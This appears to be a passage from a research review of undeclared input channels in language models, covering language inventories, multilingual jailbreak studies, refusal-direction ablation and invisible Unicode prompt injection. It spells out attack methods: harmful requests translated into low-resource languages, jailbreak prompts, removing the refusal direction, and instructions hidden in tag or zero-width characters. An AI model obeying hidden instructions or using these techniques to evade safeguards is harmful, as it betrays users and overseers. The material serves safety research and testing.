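|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 187 | 45.5 | 76.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 187 | 31.1 | 85.5% | 86.8% |
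| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 18 | 29.3 | 64.5% | 89.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 183 | 24.3 | 65.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 41 | 31.1 | 59.4% | 76.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite named only 18 languages in 20 attempts, yet for the rarest group of languages it stayed in the requested language more often than any other model. An inventory based on its lists would have missed most of the languages it can use.

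The translation and programming columns are the most relevant to input channels, because the model reads one language and answers in English or Python. Neither column cleanly measures how often the model decodes its input. Most of the prompts were machine translations, and their estimated quality was lowest for the rarest languages, so some may have been hard for anyone to read. The programming problems are translated from HumanEval, which has been public since 2021. A model could recognise a familiar problem from a few words, much as GPT-4 turned badly decoded ciphers into famous quotations.

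An appendix lists cases in which a model left out a language, or answered "no" when asked about it, and then handled it correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 answered that it could not write or speak Acehnese, a language of Sumatra, but then translated "Uroe nyoe uroe phon Nin di sikula" as "Today is Nin's first day of school". This is good evidence that the self-report left out an ability, but it doesn't strictly contradict the model's answer, because the question was about writing and speaking and the task was to read.

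Some of the other cases are weaker. GPT-5.4 answered "no" to Tagalog, but the question contained the code Q34057 instead of the language's name. Qwen 3.5 answered "no" to Banjar, which is spoken in Borneo, and then translated "Hari ini adalah hari pertama Nin di sekolah". That sentence is also ordinary Indonesian, so translating it is little evidence that the model knows Banjar. *OpenLID-v3* (2026) warns that short web texts can be valid in more than one language. A test of a rare language needs sentences that a reader of more widely spoken neighbouring languages could not guess.

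In the study's last experiment, seven copies of a model, each with a different role such as economist, doctor or lawyer, worked together on multiple-choice questions. They got 75.0% right when they all communicated in English and 67.5% when the researchers tricked each into using a different language, such as Greek, Turkish, Quechua or isiZulu.

The agents also scored each other's first answers to decide which would continue. Nearly all gave low scores to the agents using Quechua and isiZulu. Greek-speaking agents scored Turkish-speaking ones about one standard deviation below those using Western European languages, and Turkish-speaking agents did the same to Greek-speaking ones. Mukherjee and colleagues call these patterns anecdotal, and their design can't separate poor reading from poor writing or poor teamwork. But the drop in accuracy suggests that a model can accept a language as input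 and still work less well in it.

### What developers publish

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists 12 languages for Llama 4 Maverick, including Arabic, Hindi, Thai and Vietnamese. Mukherjee and colleagues, who want developers to publish versioned lists of supported languages, therefore overstate the case when they say that no major provider lists its languages in model cards or release notes. Their claim is correct if they mean a full list of the languages a model can use.

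Developers count languages in several ways. Thieffry and Martinc (2026), in *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, collected the statements for five open models, which appear here beside Llama 4:

| Model | What the developer states |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 12 supported languages, 200 in pretraining |
| Gemma 3 | More than 35 languages supported out of the box, more than 140 in pretraining |
| Qwen 3.5 | 201 languages and dialects |
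| GLM-4.7-Flash | "Multilingual", with no list |
| phi-4 | Mainly English, with about 8% multilingual training data; not intended for multilingual use |
| gpt-oss | Mainly English |

Meta pretrained Llama 4 on 200 languages, but the model card lists only 12. The card, as it appears on Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* page, puts use in any other language out of scope. This restriction doesn't stop the model from reading unlisted languages, and its safeguards may also be weaker in them. Llama 4 Maverick answered that it could not write or speak Welsh, which is not on the list, and then correctly translated a Welsh question as "Do you live here?". Welsh is therefore an undeclared channel. It is less clear whether it is also an undesigned one, because Meta deliberately pretrained the model on so many languages.

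Qwen 3.5 has the opposite mismatch, since it named only 41 languages across all its lists while its developer claims 201 languages and dialects. Alibaba (2026) gave Hawaiian, Fijian and "Niger-Congo languages" as examples of the additions. Niger-Congo is a family of well over a thousand languages, so a user can't learn much from that example. The benchmark table in Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* reports averages over 29 languages in one test and 55 in another, which could hide poor results in individual languages.

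The description "mainly English" is no more informative about what a model can read. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) tested translation between English and 274 other languages. The larger gpt-oss model, with 120 billion parameters, scored 38.3 translating into English and 30.8 translating out of it. Gemma 3, with 27 billion, scored 39.4 and 28.9. The difference in size may partly explain why the scores are so close, but a developer could not have predicted this from the models' documentation.

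### Reading a language without being able to write it

GlotLID can confirm only languages that a model writes, so the declared-support experiment will miss any that the model can read but not write. There may be many of these. Alastruey and colleagues at Meta tested translation systems on Bible text in 1,560 languages. They estimated how many languages each system understood "passably", meaning that its English translation conveyed the core meaning of most sentences. NLLB-200, an earlier Meta system for 200 languages, reached this level in 221 languages, and two new systems reached it in 416 and 440.

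In the other direction, the output of existing systems became close to random after about 300 to 400 languages. That number can't be compared directly with the 221, because "better than random" is a much lower standard than "passable". The gap between reading and writing is clearest in the new system, which read 416 languages passably but can write only about 250, partly because its developers gave it far more languages to read than to write.

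The figures for reading may be too high because English Bible verses are very common in training text, so a system could partly guess them. Alastruey and colleagues also estimated quality with an automatic measure that they had calibrated against human ratings of other text.

### Testing knowledge about languages

Researchers can also cover thousands of languages by asking models for facts about them. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) turned a linguistic atlas of 2,660 languages into multiple-choice questions on 192 features, such as whether a language has separate words for "hand" and "arm" and how many consonants it has. The atlas has gaps, so each language gets only some of the questions.

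| Method of answering | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24.6% |
| Random guessing | 23.4% |
| Always choosing the most common answer | 53.9% |

These models are older and, more fundamentally, the test doesn't measure how well they read. GPT-4o scored only 70% on questions about English, which it reads extremely well. Many fluent speakers couldn't say how many consonants their language has. Conversely, a model might have read an encyclopedia article about a language without learning to read the language.

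The results could still help a tester decide where to look first. In a sample of 100 languages with fuller data, GPT-4o's accuracy rose with the amount of digital text and other resources available (a rank correlation of 0.73). Its scores ranged from about 31% for Barasano, an Amazonian language, to 70% for Hebrew.

Asking a model questions can also miss knowledge that it has. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested grammar in 101 languages with pairs of sentences, one correct and one faulty. They asked models which sentence was correct, and separately measured which one the models gave the higher probability. The chat version of Llama 3 8B chose correctly 57% of the time when asked, but gave the correct sentence the higher probability 79% of the time. The newer Gemma 4 did better when asked (82%) than when measured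 by probability (76%). Measuring probabilities requires access to the model's internal scores, and it helps least with the rarest languages, where an inventory most needs it. The chat models averaged 63% in those languages by this measure, when guessing would give 50%.

Direct tests of comprehension avoid some of these problems but introduce others. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) gave three chatbots and native speakers short scenarios with yes-or-no questions in 12 languages. One scenario reads "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. GPT-4o scored 94% in Spanish, 92% in Catalan and 82% in English, so a language's share of the training data did not reliably predict accuracy even in this test.

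In Japanese, GPT-4o scored 59% and DeepSeek-V3 51%, while native speakers scored 98%. People use both chatbots in Japanese every day, so the low scores probably reflect hard puzzles more than an inability to read the language. A tester who required a good score on puzzles like these would leave Japanese off the inventory.

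## Safety training in languages with little training data

Mismatched generalisation, where safety training doesn't reach everything a model can read, may affect natural languages as well as codes. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, tested this on GPT-4. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, and put them into 12 languages with Google's translation service. They translated the replies back into English and labelled each one by hand, using the same three labels as Wei and colleagues. These are the results for eight of the languages and for English:

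| Language | Digital text available | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | Low | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| Scots Gaelic | Low | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Hmong | Low | 29% | 5% | 67% |
| Guarani | Low | 16% | 18% | 66% |
| Bengali | Medium | 13% | 81% | 6% |
| Thai | Medium | 10% | 86% | 4% |
| Hindi | High | 7% | 92% | 2% |
| Italian | High | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| English | High | 1% | 99% | 0% |

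The paper's best-known result, a 79% success rate, is the share of requests that GPT-4 answered in at least one of the four low-resource languages. It therefore applies to an attacker who tries all four and can tell which reply is useful. The success rates for the individual languages average 35%. The same combined measure was 22% for the four medium-resource languages and 11% for the four high-resource ones, and no single language in those two groups reached 15%.

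Encoding the same requests in Base64 worked only 0.2% of the time, and GPT-4 refused nearly all the rest. Wei and colleagues had reached 34% with Base64 that year, although on different requests. Yong and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have added protection against such attacks between the two studies. If it did, the protection covered a well-known encoding but did not extend to requests in Zulu.

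Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, tested the same version of GPT-4 on 315 harmful requests, which native speakers had translated into nine languages. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to only 10% of the requests in low-resource languages. Much of the difference from Yong's figures probably comes from the choice of languages. Deng's low-resource group was Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, while Yong and colleagues counted Bengali as medium-resource. The results for Bengali were similar, at 12.7% in Deng's study and 13.3% in Yong's. An average for "low-resource languages" is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the languages included.

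### How far the gap has narrowed

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested six newer models in ten languages. One of their two test sets was AdvBench, which allows a rough comparison with 2023. The table gives the share of plain translated requests that got a harmful answer:

| Language | GPT-4 (Yong) | GPT-4o (Atil) | Claude Sonnet 4 (Atil) | Llama 3.1 8B (Atil) |
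|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Chinese | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| Arabic | 3.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 51.9% |
| Swahili | not tested | 0.0% | 1.5% | 34.8% |
| Telugu | not tested | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.0% |

On this test, the gap has almost disappeared for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, but Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, did worse in Bengali than GPT-4 had. On the second test set, HarmBench, which was somewhat harder, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 3–8% of the 200 requests, depending on the language, and Claude Sonnet 4 to 1.5–6%. Claude's rate was lowest in Bengali and highest in English and Swahili. Yong and colleagues labelled replies by hand, whereas Atil and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and did not analyse invalid replies, so some of the low rates may reflect nonsensical replies as well as refusals.

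None of these languages was among the four that worked best in 2023. For the closest check on Zulu, Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, sent 47 harmful requests to seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with 17% in Zulu and 13% in Swahili.

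Marx and Dunaiski compare this with a harmful response rate of 83% for Swahili, which they attribute to Deng and colleagues. This comparison overstates the improvement. For plain requests, ChatGPT's harmful response rate averaged 14.9% across Deng's three low-resource languages and was 28.3% for Bengali, so the rate for Swahili cannot have been above 17%. The 83% almost certainly comes from Deng's other test, which added a jailbreak prompt (text designed to make a model ignore its safety training) to the requests.

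Government safety institutes found a moderate gap between English and nine other languages in two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. The *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, used human reviewers for each language. On average, they accepted 85% of one model's responses and 74% of the other's, and every language came within about 10–15% of English. The models were weakest against attempts to override their instructions, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one model handled only about half of these acceptably. Both models protected private information better in some of the other languages than in English.

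Plain requests are also the easiest test. Atil and colleagues repeated the HarmBench requests with a published jailbreak prompt:

| Model and test | English | German | Turkish | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain | 4% | 3% | 6% | 8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o, jailbreak prompt | 15% | 30.5% | 5% | 82% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, plain | 6% | 2.5% | 5% | 1.5% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, jailbreak prompt | 0% | 30.5% | 44% | 13% | 47.5% |
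| Llama 3.1 8B, plain | 6% | 13.5% | 46.5% | 54% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, jailbreak prompt | 94.5% | 98% | 90.5% | 72.5% | 81% |

Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the jailbreak prompt completely in English but not in German, even though German has plenty of training text. GPT-4o looked almost as safe in Bengali as in English until the researchers added the jailbreak prompt. As a defence, they had the models check their own answers, which cut GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers in Bengali from 82% to about 25%. The same defence more than doubled a small model's rate of unsafe answers to English requests without the jailbreak prompt. That model was Qwen2.5-7B.

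*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that the gap persists. That holds for small open models and for many attacks, but the review understates how much the best models have improved on plain requests. It still cites Yong's 79% as main evidence. It also reports that low-resource languages remained more vulnerable to the attacks in Atil's study, but Atil and colleagues found that the usual ranking tended to reverse under attack. The newest model in the tests described here is Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, so they provide little evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

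### Why meaning carries over better than refusal

Inside a model, each token of a prompt becomes a long list of numbers, called activations, which the model updates layer by layer. In an earlier study of English prompts, Arditi and colleagues (2024) had found that one direction in this space of numbers largely controls refusal. To find it, researchers average the activations for harmful prompts and subtract the average for harmless ones:

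r = (average for harmful prompts) − (average for harmless prompts)

They can then remove the direction r from any activation x. If r̂ is r scaled to length one, the new activation is x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂, which has no component along r.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, studied refusal in 14 languages. When they computed a refusal direction from English prompts and removed it from the models' activations, the models largely stopped refusing in the other languages too. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well. The models therefore don't have separate refusal mechanisms for each language, some of which safety training might have missed.

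Having a shared mechanism does not mean that every language triggers it equally. Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 2% of harmful requests in English, 29% in Korean and 83% in Yoruba, a West African language. Wang and colleagues found that the activations for harmful and harmless prompts were further apart in English than in other languages. Suppose that a model refuses whenever a request scores 6 or more along the refusal direction, and that these are the average scores (all invented):

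| Language | Harmless requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 9 |
| Yoruba | 4 | 5 |

The model understands the Yoruba requests and has a working refusal mechanism, but the typical harmful Yoruba request falls just short of triggering it. Adding 1 to every Yoruba score would bring the average harmful request up to the threshold. But requests vary around the average, so this would also make the model refuse some harmless ones.

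Adding the English direction strengthened refusals in the real models. It cut Gemma 2 9B's compliance from 58% to 28% in Yoruba and to zero in most other languages. But the separation measurements don't fully support the explanation. Wang and colleagues measured separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when two groups are compact and far apart. Llama's score was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German (0.22), yet the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 4% in German. Either separation is only part of the cause or the score measures it poorly.

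The pattern is tidier in Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, which adds three languages and tests one model, Qwen2.5-14B:

| Language | Harmful requests not refused | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.36 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.17 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.09 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.05 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.07 |

Adding the English direction lowered the Belarusian rate to 1%, but the Bashkir and Tajik rates only to 41% and 43%. Ivanova concludes that directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik do not reliably change refusals in any language. That seems too strong for Tajik, because removing the Tajik direction raised the rate from 5% to 33% in English and from 25% to 72% in Belarusian. Some of the shared refusal signal is therefore present in Tajik, even though the model hardly ever refuses in that language.

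### Poor refusals or poor comprehension

Ivanova's compliance rates include every reply that is not a refusal, even useless ones such as nonsense. In Belarusian, Qwen failed to refuse about 24% of the requests, but only 16% counted as successful attacks on a separate measure.

Bowen, Emmons and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce Yong's 43% success rate for Scots Gaelic and got an unexpected result, which they describe in *How to evaluate jailbreak methods*. Their benchmark paper, *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), argues that common scoring methods overstate how well jailbreaks work because they give too much credit to poor answers. Several jailbreak techniques also lowered GPT-4's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so an attacker who gets past the refusals this way may be left with a less capable model.

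Yong and colleagues had people label the responses, but they counted an attack as successful if GPT-4 engaged with the request, whether or not its answer would work. They noticed that its answers in low-resource languages were less detailed than its answers to an English jailbreak prompt. Translation also distorted some requests, so GPT-4 sometimes interpreted a "script" for hacking as a play.

But poor comprehension can't explain all of the results. Of the requests that GPT-4 clearly either answered or refused, it answered 86% in Hmong, 76% in Zulu and 49% in Scots Gaelic, compared with 14% in Bengali. Atil and colleagues also found that models tended to give more unsafe answers in languages where their general accuracy was lower (a rank correlation of −0.70). As a model's grasp of a language weakens, it seems to stop refusing reliably before it loses the ability to answer.

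When a language has too little training data, models also become unable to answer properly. In Marx and Dunaiski's tests of plain requests, the language significantly affected the mix of harmful, harmless and unrelated replies (p < 0.001), but not the share of harmful ones (p = 0.089). The tests used only 47 requests per model and language, so the second result is weak evidence that language doesn't affect the share of harmful replies. In the institutes' exercise, a model clearly failed to understand a question in Telugu about whether a man in Yokohama was someone's biological parent. It drifted into English and described where the actress Reese Witherspoon was born.

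Better translations might separate the two explanations. Marx and Dunaiski had native speakers correct machine-translated prompts and then carry on the conversation with the model. These conversations ended in harmful content 62% of the time in Zulu and 58% in Xhosa, compared with 49% and 46% for automated multi-turn conversations. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that poor translation had made the attacks less effective. But the rate also rose in English, from 73% to 88%, where no translation was needed, so much of the increase may come from people adapting to the model's replies.

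Automated judges also make errors. In the joint exercise, the language model acting as judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Most often, the judge accepted a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. Bowen and colleagues describe the opposite error, so a study that relies on an automated judge could either understate or overstate how often a model gives harmful responses.

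A cleaner test would use harmless requests of similar difficulty in the same language, as Wei and colleagues did with Base64. If a model answers harmless chemistry questions well in Zulu, poor comprehension is unlikely to explain why it answers a dangerous one.

### Training refusals in more languages

Deng and colleagues tested a simple way to make ChatGPT safer in nine languages other than English. With ChatGPT's help, they wrote 50 pairs of English requests and responses. The requests were unsafe in 30% of the pairs and ordinary in the rest. ChatGPT translated the pairs into the nine languages, and the researchers fine-tuned it on all 500 pairs, including the English ones. Unsafe answers in the nine languages fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. When the requests came with a jailbreak prompt, the rate fell from 81% but was still 60%.

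Even this small amount of training helped a good deal, but the researchers tested only the nine languages they had trained on, so the results don't show whether refusals would also improve in Zulu or Hmong. This matters for an inventory because a developer can't write safety examples for thousands of languages and has to hope that training in some carries over to others.

Later studies disagree about how well safety training carries over to languages with little training data. According to the review by Lemofouet and colleagues, Shen and colleagues (2024) found that it helps mainly in languages that were well represented in pretraining. This fits the refusal-direction experiments, since training can make more use of the shared mechanism in languages where the model already separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The review also describes work by Bu and colleagues (2026), who trained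 models to represent the same request similarly across languages, without needing sample responses in each one, and reported better results across languages. It also describes separate safety classifiers that carried over to languages left out of their training.

Other training can make refusals worse. The review describes two cases:

- Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained open models to imitate the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini. Without filtering, this raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 16.6 percentage points, because some of the o1-mini responses were ambiguous and confused the models that learned from them.
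- Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) fine-tuned models on new languages, some of them invented, using only harmless text. The models became less safe, so a developer who adds support for a language may need to repeat the safety tests in the old ones.

It is much less clear how many needless refusals this training causes. Deng and colleagues varied the share of unsafe examples in the training data from 0% to 100%, and the model became safer but less useful as the share rose. They measured usefulness as accuracy on two standard reasoning tests, which would not show, for instance, whether the model now refuses a nurse who asks in Bengali about a safe dose of a medicine. They suggest that the drop in usefulness may come from training on short, blunt refusals, and that fuller explanations might reduce it. A tester could measure needless refusals directly by pairing each harmful request with a harmless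 one on the same subject and reporting the refusal rate for both in every language.

### Dialects, scripts and mixed languages

All of these studies test each language as a single unit, but many languages have several written forms. Cantonese has no standard written form, and its speakers may use traditional or simplified Chinese characters. In the institutes' exercise, translation software often confused it with Mandarin, and so did the models in their replies. The Canadian team had to specify Hong Kong Cantonese in traditional characters. If an inventory listed only "Cantonese", readers could not tell whether this result applied to other forms.

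Transliteration, writing a language in the script of another, further complicates the list. Speakers of Tajik and Farsi largely understand each other, but Tajik uses the Cyrillic alphabet and Farsi the Arabic one. Qwen's 92% failure rate in Tajik might come from the script as much as from the language. Ivanova didn't test Farsi, or Tajik in Arabic script, which would have helped separate the effect of the script from that of the language.

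Many people also mix languages within a sentence (code-switching). Song and colleagues tested requests that combined words from several languages, and Lemofouet and colleagues report that these got past GPT-3.5's safeguards 67% of the time and GPT-4's 40%. These models are old, but the number of possible mixtures remains a problem, since 200 languages form 19,900 pairs, before counting dialects and scripts.

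Translated safety data may not cover varieties that mix several languages well. Singlish, an English-based variety spoken in Singapore, includes words from Malay and several Chinese languages. LionGuard 2, a safety classifier for Singapore, performed worse when its developers added simple translations to its training data. For a variety like Singlish, developers probably need examples from its speakers.

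## Invisible Unicode characters and a Morse-code transfer

Unicode contains characters that most screens don't display, and several widely used chatbots can read text written in them. Unlike a message in Tajik or Singlish, such text is usually invisible to a human reader.

Unicode gives each character a number, called a code point and written in base 16 after "U+". The code points from U+E0000 to U+E007F form the Tags block, which duplicates ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. Adding E0000 to an ASCII character's code point gives its tag version. The block was originally meant to attach invisible labels to text, such as the name of its language, but Cisco describes certain flag emoji as its only legitimate use today. The flag of Wales, for example, is a black flag followed by tag letters that spell "gbwls" and a tag that ends the sequence. Microsoft (2026) gives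 this example in an article on ASCII smuggling, the common name for hiding text in these characters.

Tags are invisible by design. Under the Unicode standard for emoji, which Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* quotes, a program that doesn't support tags is expected to display nothing in their place. This makes sense for flags, because an old phone then shows a plain black flag instead of one followed by five stray letters.

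Zero-width characters have everyday uses. They tell software where it may break a line or whether neighbouring letters should join, and they have no shape of their own. Any two of them can stand for 0 and 1, and so spell out a message in binary. Here is the word "Hi" in both systems:

| Letter | Ordinary code point | Tag character | Bytes of the tag character | Binary, with one zero-width character per digit |
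|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | U+0048 | U+E0048 | F3 A0 81 88 | 01001000 |
| i | U+0069 | U+E0069 | F3 A0 81 A9 | 01101001 |

Invisible characters still reach the model because a byte-level tokenizer works on a text's bytes, not its appearance. The tag versions of all 52 letters share their first three bytes and differ only in the fourth, so reading tag text is much like reading a simple substitution cipher. Zero-width binary is harder to read because the model has to combine eight characters to get each letter.

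Cisco attributes the effect to the tokenizer splitting each tag character into a tag and the original letter. This isn't quite right, since an ordinary H is the single byte 0x48, which doesn't occur in the encoding of the tag H. The model still has to map each tag character to its letter. Embrace The Red suggests that tag characters appeared in the training data, which is plausible but hard for outsiders to check.

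### Discovery and fixes

Riley Goodside, a security researcher, demonstrated the channel on Twitter on 11 January 2024 by pasting harmless-looking text into ChatGPT. An invisible instruction in the text made the chatbot generate an image. This is a form of prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material that a model processes for another person. A few days later Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, released a tool that encodes and decodes hidden text. Rehberger also showed that models can write in tags, so a reply could carry data that the user copies elsewhere without noticing. Later that year, Rehberger used tags in an attack on Microsoft Copilot that leaked personal data through hidden links.

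Applications inherit the channel from the models they use. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* describes a coding agent that was vulnerable in this way until its developer, Sourcegraph, fixed it. Rehberger reported a similar flaw in Amazon's coding assistant in July 2025 and advised the company to strip Unicode tag characters from all input before processing it, according to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*.

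Model developers have responded unevenly. In Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills*, Rehberger notes that all the major developers had received reports over two years. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began to detect hidden tags and refuse around 10 February 2026, but the claude.ai website did not yet do so for skill files. Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026) report in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* that Google has said it does not treat the channel as a security issue in Gemini and does not plan to remove it.

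Aiersilan and colleagues built a tool that lets teachers hide an instruction in an assignment for any chatbot to add a reminder about academic honesty and a code word to its reply. These additions expose a student who pastes in the assignment and submits the reply unread. The hidden text survived copying through Word, Google Docs, PDF files, email and Slack, but X (formerly Twitter) removed it from posts.

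### What Reverse CAPTCHA measured

The most detailed test of invisible text is *Reverse CAPTCHA*, the trivia test from the first section. Each hidden instruction told the model to reply with a particular wrong answer. Graves wrote it in either tags or zero-width binary, and tested each encoding under four conditions:

1. The model got no hint.
2. The prompt named the code points and told the model that they contained a hidden instruction.
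3. The prompt also gave the full decoding rules.
4. The prompt gave the full rules, and the hidden instruction was worded as an attack that told the model to ignore its earlier instructions.

With 30 questions, these eight combinations and a control with nothing hidden made 270 cases. Graves ran them at least three times with and without a tool for running Python, which produced 8,308 outputs. These are the shares of hidden instructions that each model followed, along with the figures that the paper uses to rank the models:

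| Model | Without Python | With Python | Midpoint of the two | Figure in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 44.1% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 28.9% | 30.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 10.4% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The paper labels its ranking as covering tests with tools on, but the figures are much too low for that. They are close to the midpoints between the rates with and without Python, so Graves must have pooled the two sets of tests. The small differences from the midpoints are probably due to extra runs in some conditions. Pooling doesn't change the order of the models, but quoting 47.4% as Claude Sonnet 4's rate with Python would understate it by 24 points.

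Even with Python, the rates depend heavily on hints, because a model won't usually write a program to decode text it hasn't noticed. Graves therefore treats the hinted results as a measure of capability, and argues that someone who controls only a document could not supply the hints. This argument understates the risk, because an attacker who writes the document can include a hint in it. In the Amazon demonstration, Rehberger put a short visible phrase before the hidden text to tell the assistant to decode it, and found that this made the attack more reliable.

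### Ability, willingness and filters

Graves tried to measure a model's willingness to obey separately from its ability to decode, by comparing ordinary instructions with those worded as attacks. The comparison isn't fair, because the attacks always came with full decoding rules, while a third of the ordinary instructions came with no hint. Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to follow the attacks more often (59.6% against 43.7%). Graves suggests that their forceful wording may have overridden its safety training, but the extra decoding help could also explain the difference.

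Graves's other figures allow a rough correction. Without hints, compliance was at most 1.1% without Python and 11% with it, so the rate for ordinary instructions with hints must have been well above the published average. The estimates in the third column assume that Graves ran each condition equally often:

| Model | Ordinary instructions, published average | Ordinary instructions with hints, estimated | Attack wording with full rules |
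|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.7% | 63–66% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.0% | 45–48% | 23.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.7% | 33–36% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 15–18% | 6.1% |

On this estimate, the attack wording lowered compliance in all four models, including Claude Sonnet 4. (GPT-4o-mini complied too rarely for the comparison to mean much.) The drop was especially large for GPT-5.2. Nearly all of its compliance came from zero-width text with Python available. In that setting, it followed about 70% of ordinary instructions with hints but only about 24% of the attacks, by the same kind of estimate. It had the decoding rules and Python in both cases, so the difference is probably mostly in its willingness to comply.

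The results also varied by encoding. These rates combine all the hint levels and the tests with and without Python:

| Model | Zero-width binary | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.5% | 0.1% |

Graves concludes that OpenAI's models respond more to zero-width binary and Anthropic's to Unicode tags, though Claude Haiku 4.5 is an exception. Graves suggests the difference may arise because the companies' tokenizers treat the characters differently.

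For GPT-5.2, a filter is a simpler explanation. A model that can write a program to turn zero-width binary into letters can also write an easier one that subtracts E0000 from a number. Yet GPT-5.2 hardly ever followed a tag instruction, even when it had Python and the rules. It would fail this way if OpenAI removed tag characters before the text reached the model but left zero-width characters in. Aiersilan and colleagues inferred the same for the GPT-5 series because none of its replies contained their code word, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o had followed the hidden instruction every time. They suspect that only the ChatGPT product has the filter, but Graves used the API, so the API probably has one too.

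A near-zero compliance rate can therefore mean that the model never received the message, could not decode it, refused to follow it, or even reported it. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 read the hidden text and began its reply by warning that the message contained hidden instructions, which it had not followed. Graves's scoring would give this excellent response the same zero as a failure to notice anything.

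Aiersilan and colleagues tried to separate these cases by recording whether the tags reached each model as well as whether the model complied. They report that tags don't survive tokenization in Llama 3, Llama 4 Scout or Mistral Large. That is doubtful for Llama 3, because its byte-level tokenizer cannot drop a character. More likely, the model received the bytes but couldn't interpret them, or the service hosting it removed them. An older version of Mistral Large also followed 6.25% of hidden tag instructions in a test by the security company Trend Micro, so at least some tags may have reached the model.

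A tester could settle many of these cases by checking the input token count that a model's interface reports. If adding a long invisible message doesn't raise the count, something has probably removed the message. The tester could then ask the model to repeat a harmless hidden message, which tests decoding without requiring the model to obey a stranger's instruction.

### Why the studies disagree about unhinted text

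Graves found almost no compliance without hints or Python, but Aiersilan and colleagues found a lot. In their tests up to July 2026, Claude, Gemini and Grok models and the open model Qwen3-235B produced the code word in all twelve trials. In August, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash each did so in all six trials. The prompts contained no visible clue that anything was hidden.

Graves hid instructions to give a wrong answer instead of the right one, and counted a reply only if it contained the wrong answer alone. Aiersilan and colleagues hid instructions to add something harmless to the reply, which a model can do while still doing what the user wants. The studies also used different models, and most of the later results for Claude came through its chat website. The near-zero rates in *Reverse CAPTCHA* are therefore not good evidence that models fail to decode tags spontaneously.

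Results can also vary a lot between models from the same company. Trend Micro found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 87.5% of hidden tag instructions, but Claude 3 Opus only 12.5%. Aiersilan and colleagues rate Claude 3, 3.5 and 4 as "high" in a single table row, which is too coarse for an inventory. They based their ratings partly on other people's published reports.

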